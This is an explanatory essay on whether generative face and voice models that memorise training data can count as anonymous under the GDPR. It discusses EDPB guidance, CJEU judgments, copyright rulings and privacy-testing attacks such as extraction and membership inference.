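# Can a generative model that memorises faces and voices be anonymous under the GDPR?

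## The anonymity test and the models it is now applied to

In European law, anonymous data is information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers almost everything an organisation can do with personal data but does not apply to anonymous data. Since 2014 regulators have had three criteria for telling the two apart: singling out, linkability and inference. They wrote these criteria for tables of data, such as patient or customer records with the names removed. Developers and regulators now also apply them to generative AI models, which produce new pictures or speech after training on existing ones. Some of these models can reproduce the face or voice of a person in the training data, and it is harder to decide whether such a model is anonymous than whether a table is.

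### Personal and anonymous data

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, personal data is "any information" about a natural person whom somebody has identified or could identify. A natural person is a human being, not a company, and the GDPR covers only living people. A person can be identifiable even if nobody knows their name. According to the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. The Board gives the example of a street camera. Many passers-by wear black suits and many walk dogs, but if only one of them does both, that description identifies him.

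Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the law, places anonymous information outside the regulation. This includes information that was once personal but has been processed so that the people in it are no longer identifiable. Only the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone count, judged by objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology. The EDPB, following the EU's Court of Justice, disregards a method if using it would be impossible, take disproportionate effort, or break a law that people obey in practice. The chance of identification therefore has to be insignificant in reality, but it need not be zero.

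Under the GDPR, data is either personal or anonymous. If it is personal, whoever decides what happens to it (the "controller") must have a legal basis for each use, inform the people concerned, answer their requests for access or deletion, and keep the data secure. The GDPR imposes none of these duties for anonymous data. Mistaking personal data for anonymous data is particularly damaging because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, the organisation may never have put in place the privacy notices, lawful-basis analysis, impact assessment or security controls the data required.

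### The three criteria of 2014

The criteria come from the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) (the 2014 Opinion). The Working Party, the regulators' joint advisory body until the EDPB replaced it, wrote under an older directive whose own Recital 26 had much the same wording. By then, experience had shown that deleting names was not enough. Netflix had published more than 100 million film ratings by almost 500,000 customers, with the identities removed and the ratings slightly altered. Researchers found that eight ratings, with dates known to within 14 days, were enough to single out 99% of the customers' records. In a set of phone locations covering 1.5 million people, four points were enough to single out 95% of them.

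Suppose a clinic publishes this table of its patients (the records are invented).

| Row | Born | Postcode | Job | Treated for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1981 | 1050 | Pilot | Insomnia |
| 2 | 1957 | 1050 | Nurse | Asthma |
| 3 | 1957 | 1050 | Nurse | Back pain |
| 4 | 1964 | 1070 | Teacher | Diabetes |
| 5 | 1964 | 1070 | Teacher | Diabetes |
| 6 | 1964 | 1070 | Teacher | Diabetes |

The Article 29 Working Party defined singling out as the possibility of isolating records that identify an individual. Row 1 fails this test because the table has only one pilot, so any reader can tell that the row describes a single person, though not yet which one.

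Linkability is the ability to connect at least two records about the same person or group of people, in one database or across two. For example, suppose a clinic publishes a record of a patient who has trouble sleeping, identified only as a pilot born in 1981 with the postcode 1050. If a flying club's online member list gives the same job, year of birth and postcode next to a name, anyone can link the two records and learn who the patient is.

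Inference is the possibility of deducing one attribute from others with significant probability. Rows 4 to 6 are identical, which prevents anyone from singling out a teacher but does not protect the teachers against inference. A neighbour who knows that a certain teacher born in 1964 goes to this clinic learns that she has diabetes, without finding out which row is hers. Only the two nurses have some protection, and it is weak, because a guess about which one has asthma is right half the time.

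The Working Party thought that a method meeting all three criteria would withstand the most likely and reasonable attempts at identification, but it did not expect any single technique to meet them all. It rated seven techniques, from swapping names for codes to differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result), and found none that clearly eliminated all three risks. If a method fails a criterion, the Opinion calls for a thorough evaluation of the identification risks, so the failure does not by itself settle whether the data are anonymous. Elsewhere, however, the same Opinion describes an effective solution as one that prevents all parties from singling out, linking and inference, and a cautious reader could easily take the three criteria as absolute requirements.

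### The 2026 draft

The EDPB's draft Guidelines, adopted on 7 July 2026, settle that ambiguity and keep the three criteria under new names.

Data meets the first criterion, No Record Isolation, when no combination of attribute values in it is unique to one person. A "record" here is all the data known to concern the same person. It may span several rows of a table, and in a collection of face photographs it may be one, several or all of the pictures of one person. The more a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) repeats the draft's example of a table of five patients with sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis, in which all five combinations are unique. A colour picture 512 pixels square consists of 786,432 numbers, and no two people's portraits will share them all, so a folder of portraits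 fails this criterion even if it contains no names.

Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that No Linkage concerns links between a record and one in a different dataset that certainly, or very likely, belongs to the same person. It no longer covers links within a single dataset, presumably because the new definition of a record already groups the linked data together. The lawyers Fritz and Pfleger (2026) describe the accompanying example, in which a board game shop deletes its customers' details but keeps the list of what each of them bought. Someone could still match the purchases to collectors by using a public website where people record the games they own.

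The No Inference criterion has changed most. The 2014 wording covered any deduction made with significant probability, including the kind that people collect statistics to make. The EDPB now counts only inferences that are both specific and meaningful. A specific inference concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and it must rest on the data under test, so that general knowledge or facts about the population would not have yielded it.

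In one of the Board's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 between them, and an internal paper shows that five of them earn €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000, so the criterion is not met. In another, a bank finds in its old loan records that people with a certain profile tend to default, and it applies this finding to a new applicant. This may harm the applicant badly, but the records can still meet the criterion because they never contained his data.

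Where it is hard to trace how an inference came about, the Board suggests comparing two versions of the data, one produced from the full original dataset and one from a copy without the person's records. If the inference works equally well with both versions, it draws on data about similar people, but if it works only with the first, it draws on the person's own records. This comparison takes a few seconds for a table of averages, but for an AI model it requires training a second model.

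The draft explicitly mentions models. If someone prompts a model with details about a particular individual and gets back meaningful new information about that individual, the model violates No Inference. In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models (the 2024 Opinion), the Board had already rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous.

Passing all three criteria is enough for data to count as anonymous, though the draft's wording varies. Its summary says such data "can be safely considered anonymous", while a later passage uses the weaker "may be regarded as anonymous". Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) also notes this inconsistency. The Berlin data protection commissioner, whose office led the drafting, announced the rule without this variation, saying that data that meets the three criteria can count as anonymous and that failing one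 calls for further analysis (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2026).

That further analysis depends on the difference between an isolated record and a singled-out person. William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026) conflates the two, but the draft distinguishes them. A record is isolated if no other row in the data is like it, while a person is singled out if somebody can distinguish them precisely enough to treat them differently. PPC Land recounts the Board's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, so the survey fails No Record Isolation. But if nothing in the answers leads back to the person who wrote them, nobody can single that person out, and the survey can still be anonymous.

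An identification technique succeeds if its result is precise and reliable enough to act on, even if it is not certain. It only has to work against one person in a large dataset, but the person using it must know when it has worked. Someone who guesses the salaries of a whole workforce and gets one right has not identified anyone if they cannot tell which guess was correct.

The EDPB's draft on anonymisation was open for comments from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and by early December the EDPB had not published a final version. That could take a long time. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which explain when a controller may rely on a "legitimate interest" as its legal basis, went out for consultation in October 2024 and were finalised on 10 November 2026, twenty-five months later. Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026) expects the essence of the anonymisation draft to survive. It also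 notes that the European Commission has proposed adding to the GDPR's definition of personal data in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would change the legal basis of the draft. Meanwhile, the 2014 Opinion keeps some practical force, because the EDPB does not expect anyone who found a dataset anonymous under it to repeat the assessment.

### When a face or a voice is personal data, and when it is biometric

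A photograph of a person is information about that person, and the EDPB lists pictures and videos among the clearest examples. It is personal data only if somebody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. The person in a sharp portrait is nearly always identifiable, because friends and colleagues can recognise them at a glance and strangers can use face-search websites. A distant figure facing away from the camera may not be. The same test applies to speech, but a speaker can be identified from a recording in two ways, by the sound of their voice and by what they talk about. One of the draft's examples of an identifying description is "the one with the northern accent".

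Biometric data is a narrower category with stricter rules. Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines it as personal data produced by specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Under Recital 51, photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that make unique identification or authentication possible. A staff portrait on a company website is therefore ordinary personal data. But if the software at a security gate turns that portrait into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for pictures of the same person, and compares it with the face in front of the camera, the embedding is biometric data. So is a voiceprint that a bank's software computes from a recording of a customer's call. Article 9 forbids processing biometric data to identify people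 uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

### How the models are trained

Many image generators are diffusion models, and what these do is remove noise. Training begins with a photograph. The software picks a noise level at random and mixes in that much random speckle, anywhere from a light grain to a complete snowstorm. A neural network receives the speckled picture and outputs an estimate of the speckle. The software compares this with the speckle it really added and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that together make up the model, so that the error would be slightly smaller next time. Write x for the photograph, ε for the noise and t for the noise level. The network receives

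x_t = a_t·x + b_t·ε,

where a_t shrinks and b_t grows as t rises, and training lowers the average of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖², the squared gap between the true noise and the network's estimate ε̂. The software repeats this over the whole collection, many times. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at a time until an image is left. If the photographs came with captions, the network received those as well, and a user can steer the result with text.

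A speech synthesiser trains on recordings and their transcripts. Software first converts each recording into a form that is easier to predict than raw sound. This may be a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, or a sequence of codes that each represent a very short piece of audio. The network receives the transcript and something that indicates the speaker, often an embedding or a few seconds of the voice, and predicts the spectrogram or the next code. The software again measures the error and adjusts the weights. After training, a user can supply new text and a voice sample to generate speech in that voice, even if the training data did not include that speaker.

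Neither kind of model keeps the recordings as files. Developers want the weights to capture general patterns, such as where eyes sit in a face, how skin reflects light, and how pitch rises at the end of a question. A model memorises when it retains details of particular training items beyond these patterns, for instance one woman's portrait with her scarf and the crooked bookshelf behind her.

Memorisation can result from the training method itself. If a diffusion network reached the lowest possible error on its training photographs, its estimate for any noisy image would depend on those photographs alone. A generator built on it would end up at one of them, whatever noise it started from. Real networks produce new faces because they fall short of this optimum and smooth over the gaps between examples. A network can come much closer to the optimum for a photograph that occurs hundreds of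 times in the data.

### A company with a face generator

A hypothetical company trains a face generator on 5 million photographs of 1 million people. It wants to call the finished model anonymous, because it could then sell or publish the model without any duties under the GDPR. The photographs are personal data whether or not the model is anonymous, and training on them is processing that needs a legal basis. If the company used face recognition to work out which pictures show the same person, it has also handled biometric data. The open question is whether the model's weights are personal data too.

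If a model trained on five million photographs of one million people has one gigabyte of weights, that is 200 bytes per photograph, or about two lines of text. The model therefore cannot hold all the photographs in recognisable form, but it can hold some. For datasets, the EDPB requires the chance of identification to be insignificant for every individual included. If the same applies to models, this model is not anonymous if it produces one person's portrait on request, however well hidden the other 999,999 people are.

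The company also has no rows to inspect. Anyone can read through the clinic's table and find the only pilot, but a model's weights are a long list of numbers, none of which belongs to a particular person. The company therefore has to apply the criteria by testing what the model does. It can try to extract a training portrait, check whether a generated face matches a real person in another collection, and test whether the model's behaviour reveals that someone's photographs were in the training data.

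## Deciding whether a trained model can hold personal data

The company with the face generator first has to decide whether its weights need testing for personal data. If weights cannot hold personal data, the company can skip the tests and consider only the pictures the model generates. A German regulator has argued that language models, the models behind chatbots, do not hold personal data in their weights.

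### The Hamburg argument

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, distinguishes a language model from the system around it, such as a chatbot, which also has a user interface, filters and often a search function. The authority accepts that a chatbot's answers can contain personal data, and that whoever runs the chatbot must then handle requests to see, correct or delete that data. It holds that the model itself contains no personal data, so a company that only stores a language model on its server would not be doing anything the GDPR regulates.

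The technical half of the argument is about how these models take in text. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are mostly shorter than a word and come from a fixed list of several tens of thousands. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model has no entry for Mia Müller, only numbers that make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts and "he" (as in *Mühe*, effort) in others. The authority also considers that the weights are not an encrypted copy of the text, because no key can turn them back into the complete original.

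The legal half starts from the kinds of information that the EU's Court of Justice has so far accepted as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. The authority argues that each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, while the fragment "ller" and the frequency with which it follows "Mü" do not. If the information in the weights does not relate to anyone, the difficulty of identification is irrelevant. The authority also cites its Danish counterpart, which had compared a model to a statistical report containing only aggregated results.

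Researchers have got language models to repeat training text, including personal details, which is a problem for this position. The authority replies that some matches may be coincidence and that real extraction takes disproportionate effort. One team put the cost of its attack at $200, but the authority says this covered only 25 million queries, not the expertise or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell a memorised detail from an invented one. Getting round a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

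The paper's best point is the one about comparison. Two years later, the EDPB's draft Guidelines likewise required that an attacker be able to tell when an identification has worked. The point about effort is less convincing now, because the EDPB wrote in the same draft that time and cost would not generally prevent anyone from running the known techniques, and that AI agents will probably make them cheaper still.

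The argument that a model holds only fragments, and therefore no personal data, would also rule out personal data in ordinary text. Any written statement about Mia Müller consists of letters that everybody shares, and their order makes it a statement about her. The test for a model is therefore whether its weights preserve the order. Suppose a model, given the start of a passage, assigns each correct next token a probability of 99%. It then reproduces a fifty-token passage in full with a probability of 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 50% per token, the probability is 0.5^50, which is less than one in a thousand million million. Both passages exist in the model only as probabilities, but someone with the opening words could realistically retrieve only the first.

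### From text to faces and voices

The Hamburg authority wrote only about language models, and its reasoning applies to some image and sound models better than others. It fits best where a speech synthesiser predicts audio codes, because these, like a language model's tokens, come from a fixed list, and recordings of every speaker use the same ones. But the same objection applies, because a long enough sequence of codes is a recording of somebody's voice.

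A typical diffusion model has no such list. It estimates the noise in the whole picture at once, so the nearest thing to a token is a pixel or a small patch. No single pixel relates to anyone. A JPEG file stores a picture as a mixture of standard wave patterns that all JPEGs share. None of those patterns relates to anyone either, yet a JPEG portrait is clearly personal data.

Coincidence is also a much weaker defence for pictures than for text. A model could produce the sentence "Mia Müller has lied" by chance, and the sentence might then concern several women of that name or none. A picture that matches a training portrait down to the scarf and the crooked bookshelf is not a coincidence. Faces also identify people more directly than names, which usually need some further detail to single out one person. A colleague of the woman in the portrait would recognise her without access to the training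 data, though he might wonder whether the model had invented a lookalike. The Hamburg paper therefore offers weak support to the developer of a face generator.

### The case that weights can be personal data

Veale, Binns and Edwards made the opposing argument about machine learning models in general in *Algorithms that remember* (2018), before the current generators existed. They consider two attacks on a model trained on personal data. In both, the attacker can use the model and holds another dataset about some of the same people. In a model inversion attack, the attacker recovers some columns of the training data for the people who appear in both datasets. In a membership inference attack, the attacker recovers none of those columns but can learn which people in their own dataset were also in the training data.

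They compare an invertible model with pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key separately. The GDPR expressly treats such data as personal. In this comparison, M(B) is the coded table and A is the key. Someone else holding A does not help the model's owner, because the Court of Justice has ruled that one party need not hold all the information needed to identify a person. They also think that revealing someone's presence in a dataset is enough to make a model personal data, because the Court reads "any information" broadly enough to include that fact.

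Veale and colleagues could point to earlier research that had reconstructed pictures from a face recognition system. Skilled crowdworkers could use one of these pictures to pick the right person from a line-up with 95% accuracy. But Veale and colleagues knew of no such attack outside research, and they were uneasy about their own conclusion because it makes people's rights depend on a security flaw, so that someone whose data shaped a well-defended model has no rights over it. The comparison with pseudonymised data is also inexact, because a key restores each coded row exactly, whereas inversion yields estimates, some of them wrong.

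Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) answer the Hamburg and Danish authorities in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They argue that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR, since otherwise an MP3 file would not be personal data either. They also argue that a language model, unlike a statistical report, lets someone type in a name and get back details about that person. Finally, they argue that data need not be accurate to be personal, since even a blurred photograph may identify someone.

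Their fourth reply is an experiment on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The model completed a sentence about the last name of the president of the USA with "Trump". They used an editing tool to change the weights so that it gave "Macron" instead. After the edit, its answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower was unchanged, but it still answered "Trump" to a reworded question about the president. They conclude that the weights store personal data and that people can edit it. The experiment shows that weights hold facts about a man who appears in very many documents. It is not evidence about someone with five photographs in a collection of five million, and the failure on the reworded question suggests that even a famous fact is not stored in a single place where a developer could delete it.

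Other German regulators did not follow Hamburg. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that in October 2024 the state's authority thought that data encoded as numbers could identify a person, and told providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output.

### Two courts on what weights contain

In November 2025 two courts, a week apart, ruled on whether weights contain copies of the training material. Both cases were about copyright.

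GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies in Munich. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised lyrics by nine well-known German authors and returned large parts of them verbatim in response to simple queries. The court essentially upheld the claim. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court held that copyright law permits neither storing the lyrics in the model's parameters nor reproducing them in its output.

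In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training after admitting it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), the remaining issue was whether Stability AI infringed copyright by importing and distributing the finished model, which required the model to be an "infringing copy". The judge found that it was not, and described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI*, 2025).

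The two rulings nearly contradict each other in their reasoning about weights, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents them as a direct contradiction. But the judges had different evidence, and a judge has little reason to find copies inside a model without evidence that it outputs them. In Munich, the chatbot had output the lyrics. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, Getty seems to have been unable to establish that Stable Diffusion had produced nearly identical copies, although researchers had by then extracted other training photographs from an early version of it.

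Both losing sides appealed. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In December 2025, Getty obtained permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and the Court of Appeal hearing was scheduled for the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Munich judges mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was to clarify some of the same questions.

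Even final copyright judgments would not settle whether the company's weights are personal data, because copyright protects works and the GDPR protects people. A model that memorises a photograph of an empty beach may contain a copy of a work but no information about anyone. Conversely, if a model can generate a recognisable woman in a pose she never struck, it may contain information about her without reproducing any photograph. The fact that her pictures were in the training data can also be personal data, even though it is not a copy of any work. Copyright law also has no equivalent to the GDPR's test of whether somebody could identify her by means reasonably likely to be used.

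One finding from the Munich case does apply to personal data. The judges treated lyrics as present in the weights because users could extract them, even though no part of the file reads like a lyric. This weakens the technical part of the Hamburg argument. The court did not consider the legal part, that weights do not relate to a person, because GEMA did not have to show that a song identified anybody.

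### The Board's answer

Seven weeks after the Hamburg paper, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it does not. The opinion begins with models built to reproduce someone from the training data, which cannot be anonymous. Its example is a generative model fine-tuned, or trained further, on one person's voice recordings to mimic their voice. The same reasoning should cover an image model fine-tuned on twenty photographs of a friend to put him in new scenes. It does not automatically cover a speech synthesiser that imitates whatever sample a user supplies, because the synthesiser is not designed to reproduce the voices it was trained on.

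For all other models, the Board requires a case-by-case assessment. Personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, as mathematical objects that differ from the original data but still retain its information. This information can still be personal data even if software is needed to reveal its connection with a person, or if the output is partly wrong. Hamburg's argument from fragments therefore fails, because it is about format. Its other argument could still succeed, because a model counts as anonymous if nobody could obtain the data by reasonable means.

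The Board turns this into two conditions. The likelihood of directly extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model must be insignificant. So must the likelihood of obtaining such data from queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so the company's generator fails if even one person's data is retrievable.

In an earlier paragraph, the Board stated the second condition more strictly, asking for evidence that "any output" does not relate to the people in the training data. Under a literal reading, a generator that produced a training face once in a billion pictures would fail that condition. The later version, which requires only that the likelihood be insignificant, fits the case law better and is the one the Board repeats in its summary.

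The first condition means that the company cannot rely on filters. Software that blocks certain prompts, or checks each picture before the user sees it, reduces what people obtain from queries. It does not stop someone who has the weights from running the model without the filter, and the Board says an assessment should also consider direct access to the model.

The Board wrote that most models trained on personal data will need a thorough evaluation, and one of its scenarios about unlawful training assumes that the resulting model is anonymous. Some researchers go further. Nolte and colleagues take the Board's answer to imply that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that memorisation is itself a form of processing that needs legal justification.

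### Criteria for records, applied to a file without records

The Board also directed regulators to the three criteria of 2014, but its description of AI models, read literally, makes two of them too easy to meet. It observed that AI models usually do not contain records that anyone could directly isolate or link, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships. A list of weights contains no attribute values about anyone, so it meets No Record Isolation, and it has no records to link, so it also meets No Linkage. The company's generator would therefore meet both criteria without being tested, even if it returned a training portrait every time.

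The No Inference criterion still applies, and the EDPB's 2026 draft discusses models almost entirely under it. The draft groups models with aggregate data, meaning data about groups that contains no individual records, and treats extraction as a sophisticated way of inferring a record from an aggregate. One criterion must then cover what three would otherwise cover, and unlike the other two, it counts only specific and meaningful inferences.

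Suppose a generic prompt returns the portrait of the woman with the scarf, and nobody at the company knows who she is. If the portrait were stored in a folder, the folder would fail No Record Isolation at once, and the company would have to investigate whether anyone could single her out. Under No Inference alone, the company must first decide whether she is identifiable and whether the picture reveals anything that matters to her. A developer in a hurry could easily decide that it reveals nothing important and not investigate further.

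A functional reading instead applies the criteria to whatever someone can extract from the weights. The extracted portrait is unique, so it fails No Record Isolation. If a face-search website matches it to her professional profile, it fails No Linkage. And if the training photographs came from a skin clinic, the portrait shows that she was a patient there, so it fails No Inference too.

The draft gives more support to the functional reading. The Board writes that information may relate to a person even if revealing the link takes some processing, and that this is particularly true of aggregate data. It wants testers to analyse further any inference that might help identification, even one that looks harmless at first, and to apply the three criteria again to any newly linked data. A ZIP archive of the clinic's rows does not contain them in readable form either, and no regulator would treat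 the archive as anonymous for that reason.

The functional reading has a weakness, because a model can output personal data that it does not contain. Nolte and colleagues mention a user who asks a language model to check the spelling of a CV. The output is full of personal data, all of which the user has just typed in. Likewise, a speech model given ten seconds of a stranger's voice will speak in that voice, whether or not the stranger was in the training data. The functional reading therefore needs the Board's comparison with a version made without the person's records, so that a tester does not attribute to the weights what the user put into the prompt. If a model trained without the woman's photographs returns her portrait just as readily, the information came from somewhere else.

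### From criteria to attacks

Applying the functional reading requires a test of the model for each criterion. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) does this for models that generate tables of artificial data, such as invented patient records with realistic statistics.

They test singling out with a differencing attack. The attacker queries the model many times, looks for unusually specific or recurring outputs, and then checks whether the model behaves differently when a suspected person's record is missing from the training data. They test linkability with membership inference. The attacker trains several imitation models, some with the target's record and some without, and sees which group the real model resembles. They test inference with attribute inference, in which the attacker knows part of a record and tries to deduce the rest.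 They count only what the model reveals because the person was in the training data, much as the Board does. A reconstruction attack, which recovers a whole record, is relevant to all three criteria.

Ganev and De Cristofaro call the mapping non-exhaustive, and it is least complete for singling out, for which their table lists no published attack. Linkability is the more serious problem under the 2026 draft. They reason that successful membership inference links a known record to the training data, but concede that it does not capture links between generated records and outside databases. No Linkage now covers those outside links, while the EDPB puts membership inference under No Inference. In the EDPB's example of a dataset about a rowing club, anyone who can tell that Alex was in the original data knows that Alex is a member.

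For a face generator the attacks therefore need rearranging. The last column of the table follows the Board's draft.

| Criterion | Tables: Ganev and De Cristofaro | Faces: arrangement under the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out (No Record Isolation) | Differencing attack | Extract a training portrait |
| Linkability (No Linkage) | Membership inference | Match a generated face to a real person in another collection |
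| Inference (No Inference) | Attribute inference | Find out whether someone's photographs were in the training data, or deduce another fact about them |
| All three | Reconstruction of a whole record | Extract a training portrait, then match it and draw conclusions from it |

Ganev and De Cristofaro set no attack success rate above which a model stops being anonymous, but they do list what each published attack requires. Some need only the generated data, others the ability to query the model, and others the weights themselves. The same model can resist the first kind and fail the last, so a test result means little unless the tester specifies what access the attacker has. Under the definition in VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. If a company publishes its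 model's weights, anyone could do either.

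## Deciding for whom the model has to be anonymous

The company with the face generator could keep the model for its own staff, charge customers for pictures, or put the weights online for anyone to download. Whether the model is anonymous may depend on this choice. Under EU case law, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another if only the first can identify the people in it. The company therefore has to decide who will have access to the model before it can design a useful test.

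### Four judgments about identifiability

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) developed this rule between 2016 and 2025 in cases about website visitors, trucks, a press release and a failed bank, none of which involved AI.

Patrick Breyer objected to German federal websites that logged their visitors' IP addresses. His internet provider gave him a new address for each connection, so only the provider knew who he was. The German judges asked whether to apply an "objective" criterion, under which the address is personal data if anybody can identify the visitor, or a "relative" one, under which it depends on the holder. In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU held that the address was personal data for the website operator if the operator had legal means of using the provider's information to identify him. German law did not let the provider give his name directly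 to the operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could obtain it from the provider, and the Court thought this was enough.

In 2023 the CJEU ruled on a dispute over vehicle identification numbers, which manufacturers give to individual vehicles. An association of German parts dealers wanted better access to the truck maker Scania's repair data. The Court held that such a number is not personal data in itself but becomes personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a human being, for instance through the registration certificate, which lists the number with the holder's name and address. If the dealers could do this, which the German court had to check, the number was personal data for them and also "indirectly" for Scania, which would be supplying it. A developer who cannot identify anyone may therefore still be handling personal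 data if its customers can identify someone.

*OC v Commission* concerned a May 2020 press release in which the EU's anti-fraud office announced that it had uncovered fraud by a Greek scientist. The release did not name her, but it mentioned that she was young, that her father worked at the same university, and that her grant was about €1.1 million. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. The General Court, the EU's lower court, held that the release contained no personal data because an average reader could not have identified her. The higher court disagreed in *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024). People in her field could recognise her, and strangers could find her by reading through about 70 project descriptions on the funding agency's website. She did not have to prove that any of them had done so. According to *General Court Orders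 Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* (Wahl, 2025), the Commission was later ordered to pay her €50,000, and Greek courts cleared her of all the fraud office's charges.

The most recent case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned data that one organisation had coded before passing it to another. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, replacing each person's identity with a code that only the SRB could link back to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told these people that Deloitte might receive their comments.

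The Court held in September 2025 that coded data is not always personal data for everyone, according to its press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They could be anonymous for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the people who wrote them by cross-checking with other information. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could do either, and sent the case back to the General Court.

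The SRB still lost on its duty to inform the people who had commented. That duty arose when it collected the comments, so only its own ability to identify people mattered. By the same reasoning, if the company collects portraits directly from people and knows that it will pass the portraits to a contractor, it has to tell those people at the time of collection, even if the contractor will not be able to identify them.

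### Whose abilities count

The EDPB had backed the EDPS in court, but its 2026 draft follows the judgment. The EDPB tells an organisation to begin by asking for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. The organisation can ignore anyone who has no access to the data, no meaningful connection with those who do, and no likely way of receiving it. A contractor who works on a client's instructions assesses the data from the client's perspective. If a retailer hires an agency to analyse its customer records, the records are personal data for both. For the same reason, the company cannot make its weights anonymous by renting a server from a cloud provider that has never seen the photographs. But if a research institute receives coded patient records from a hospital and decides for itself what to do with them, it assesses them from its own perspective.

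The draft offers two ways to carry out the assessment. Under the contextual approach, the company examines what each possible holder could do. This follows the law most closely, but the company may overlook somebody's abilities and wrongly call the model anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the company ignores the differences between holders and assumes that if an identification method is available to somebody, any holder could use it. The likely mistake is then to treat anonymous data as personal. The company can combine the two by first looking for any attack that might work and then checking whether a real recipient could carry it out. A complainant cannot rely on the simplified approach to prove that the company holds personal data, because that approach can be stricter than the law.

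For the contextual approach, the EDPB lists objective factors that determine which means someone is reasonably likely to use:

- the properties of the data, such as how unique and precise it is
- the context, including any effective and permanent restrictions on access
- the additional information needed for identification, and the chance of obtaining it
- the time and money it would take to obtain that information
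- the available technology and its foreseeable development

For the face generator, the company has to consider how sharp an extracted portrait is, who can run the model, and whether named photographs of the same people are online. It also has to consider attacks that do not work yet but probably will while the model is in use.

The EDPB advises against relying on a lack of motive to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change. Someone may also identify a person by accident, or because outside circumstances force them to. The company can consider whether the result would be valuable enough to justify the effort, but this value need not be financial. For example, a stalker may be willing to spend weeks finding the name behind a portrait, even if that name would be worthless to an advertiser.

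The EDPB assumes that people will not use illegal methods to identify someone unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the risks, poorly protected data or earlier breaches in comparable situations. In one of the draft's examples, a media company shares data with a public authority and keeps the information needed to identify people on servers with outdated security. The authority will not hack the servers, so the data is anonymous for the authority. But foreign hackers might intercept the data and break into the servers, and similar break-ins have already happened. The company decides to improve its security before testing again whether the data is anonymous.

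A contract does not count as a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB accepts contractual terms only as a supplement to technical measures, and wants those terms to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. A licence that forbids users from identifying anyone in the generated pictures would therefore do little to make a model anonymous if strangers can download it.

The EDPB also treats an attack as a means available to a business partner who cannot run it but could easily hire someone who can. Following the Scania and SRB judgments, it applies similar reasoning to data transfers. If a holder is reasonably likely to transfer the data, and nobody can rule out that the recipient could identify the people in it, the data is personal for the transfer and for whatever the recipient does with it. It is also indirectly personal for the holder.

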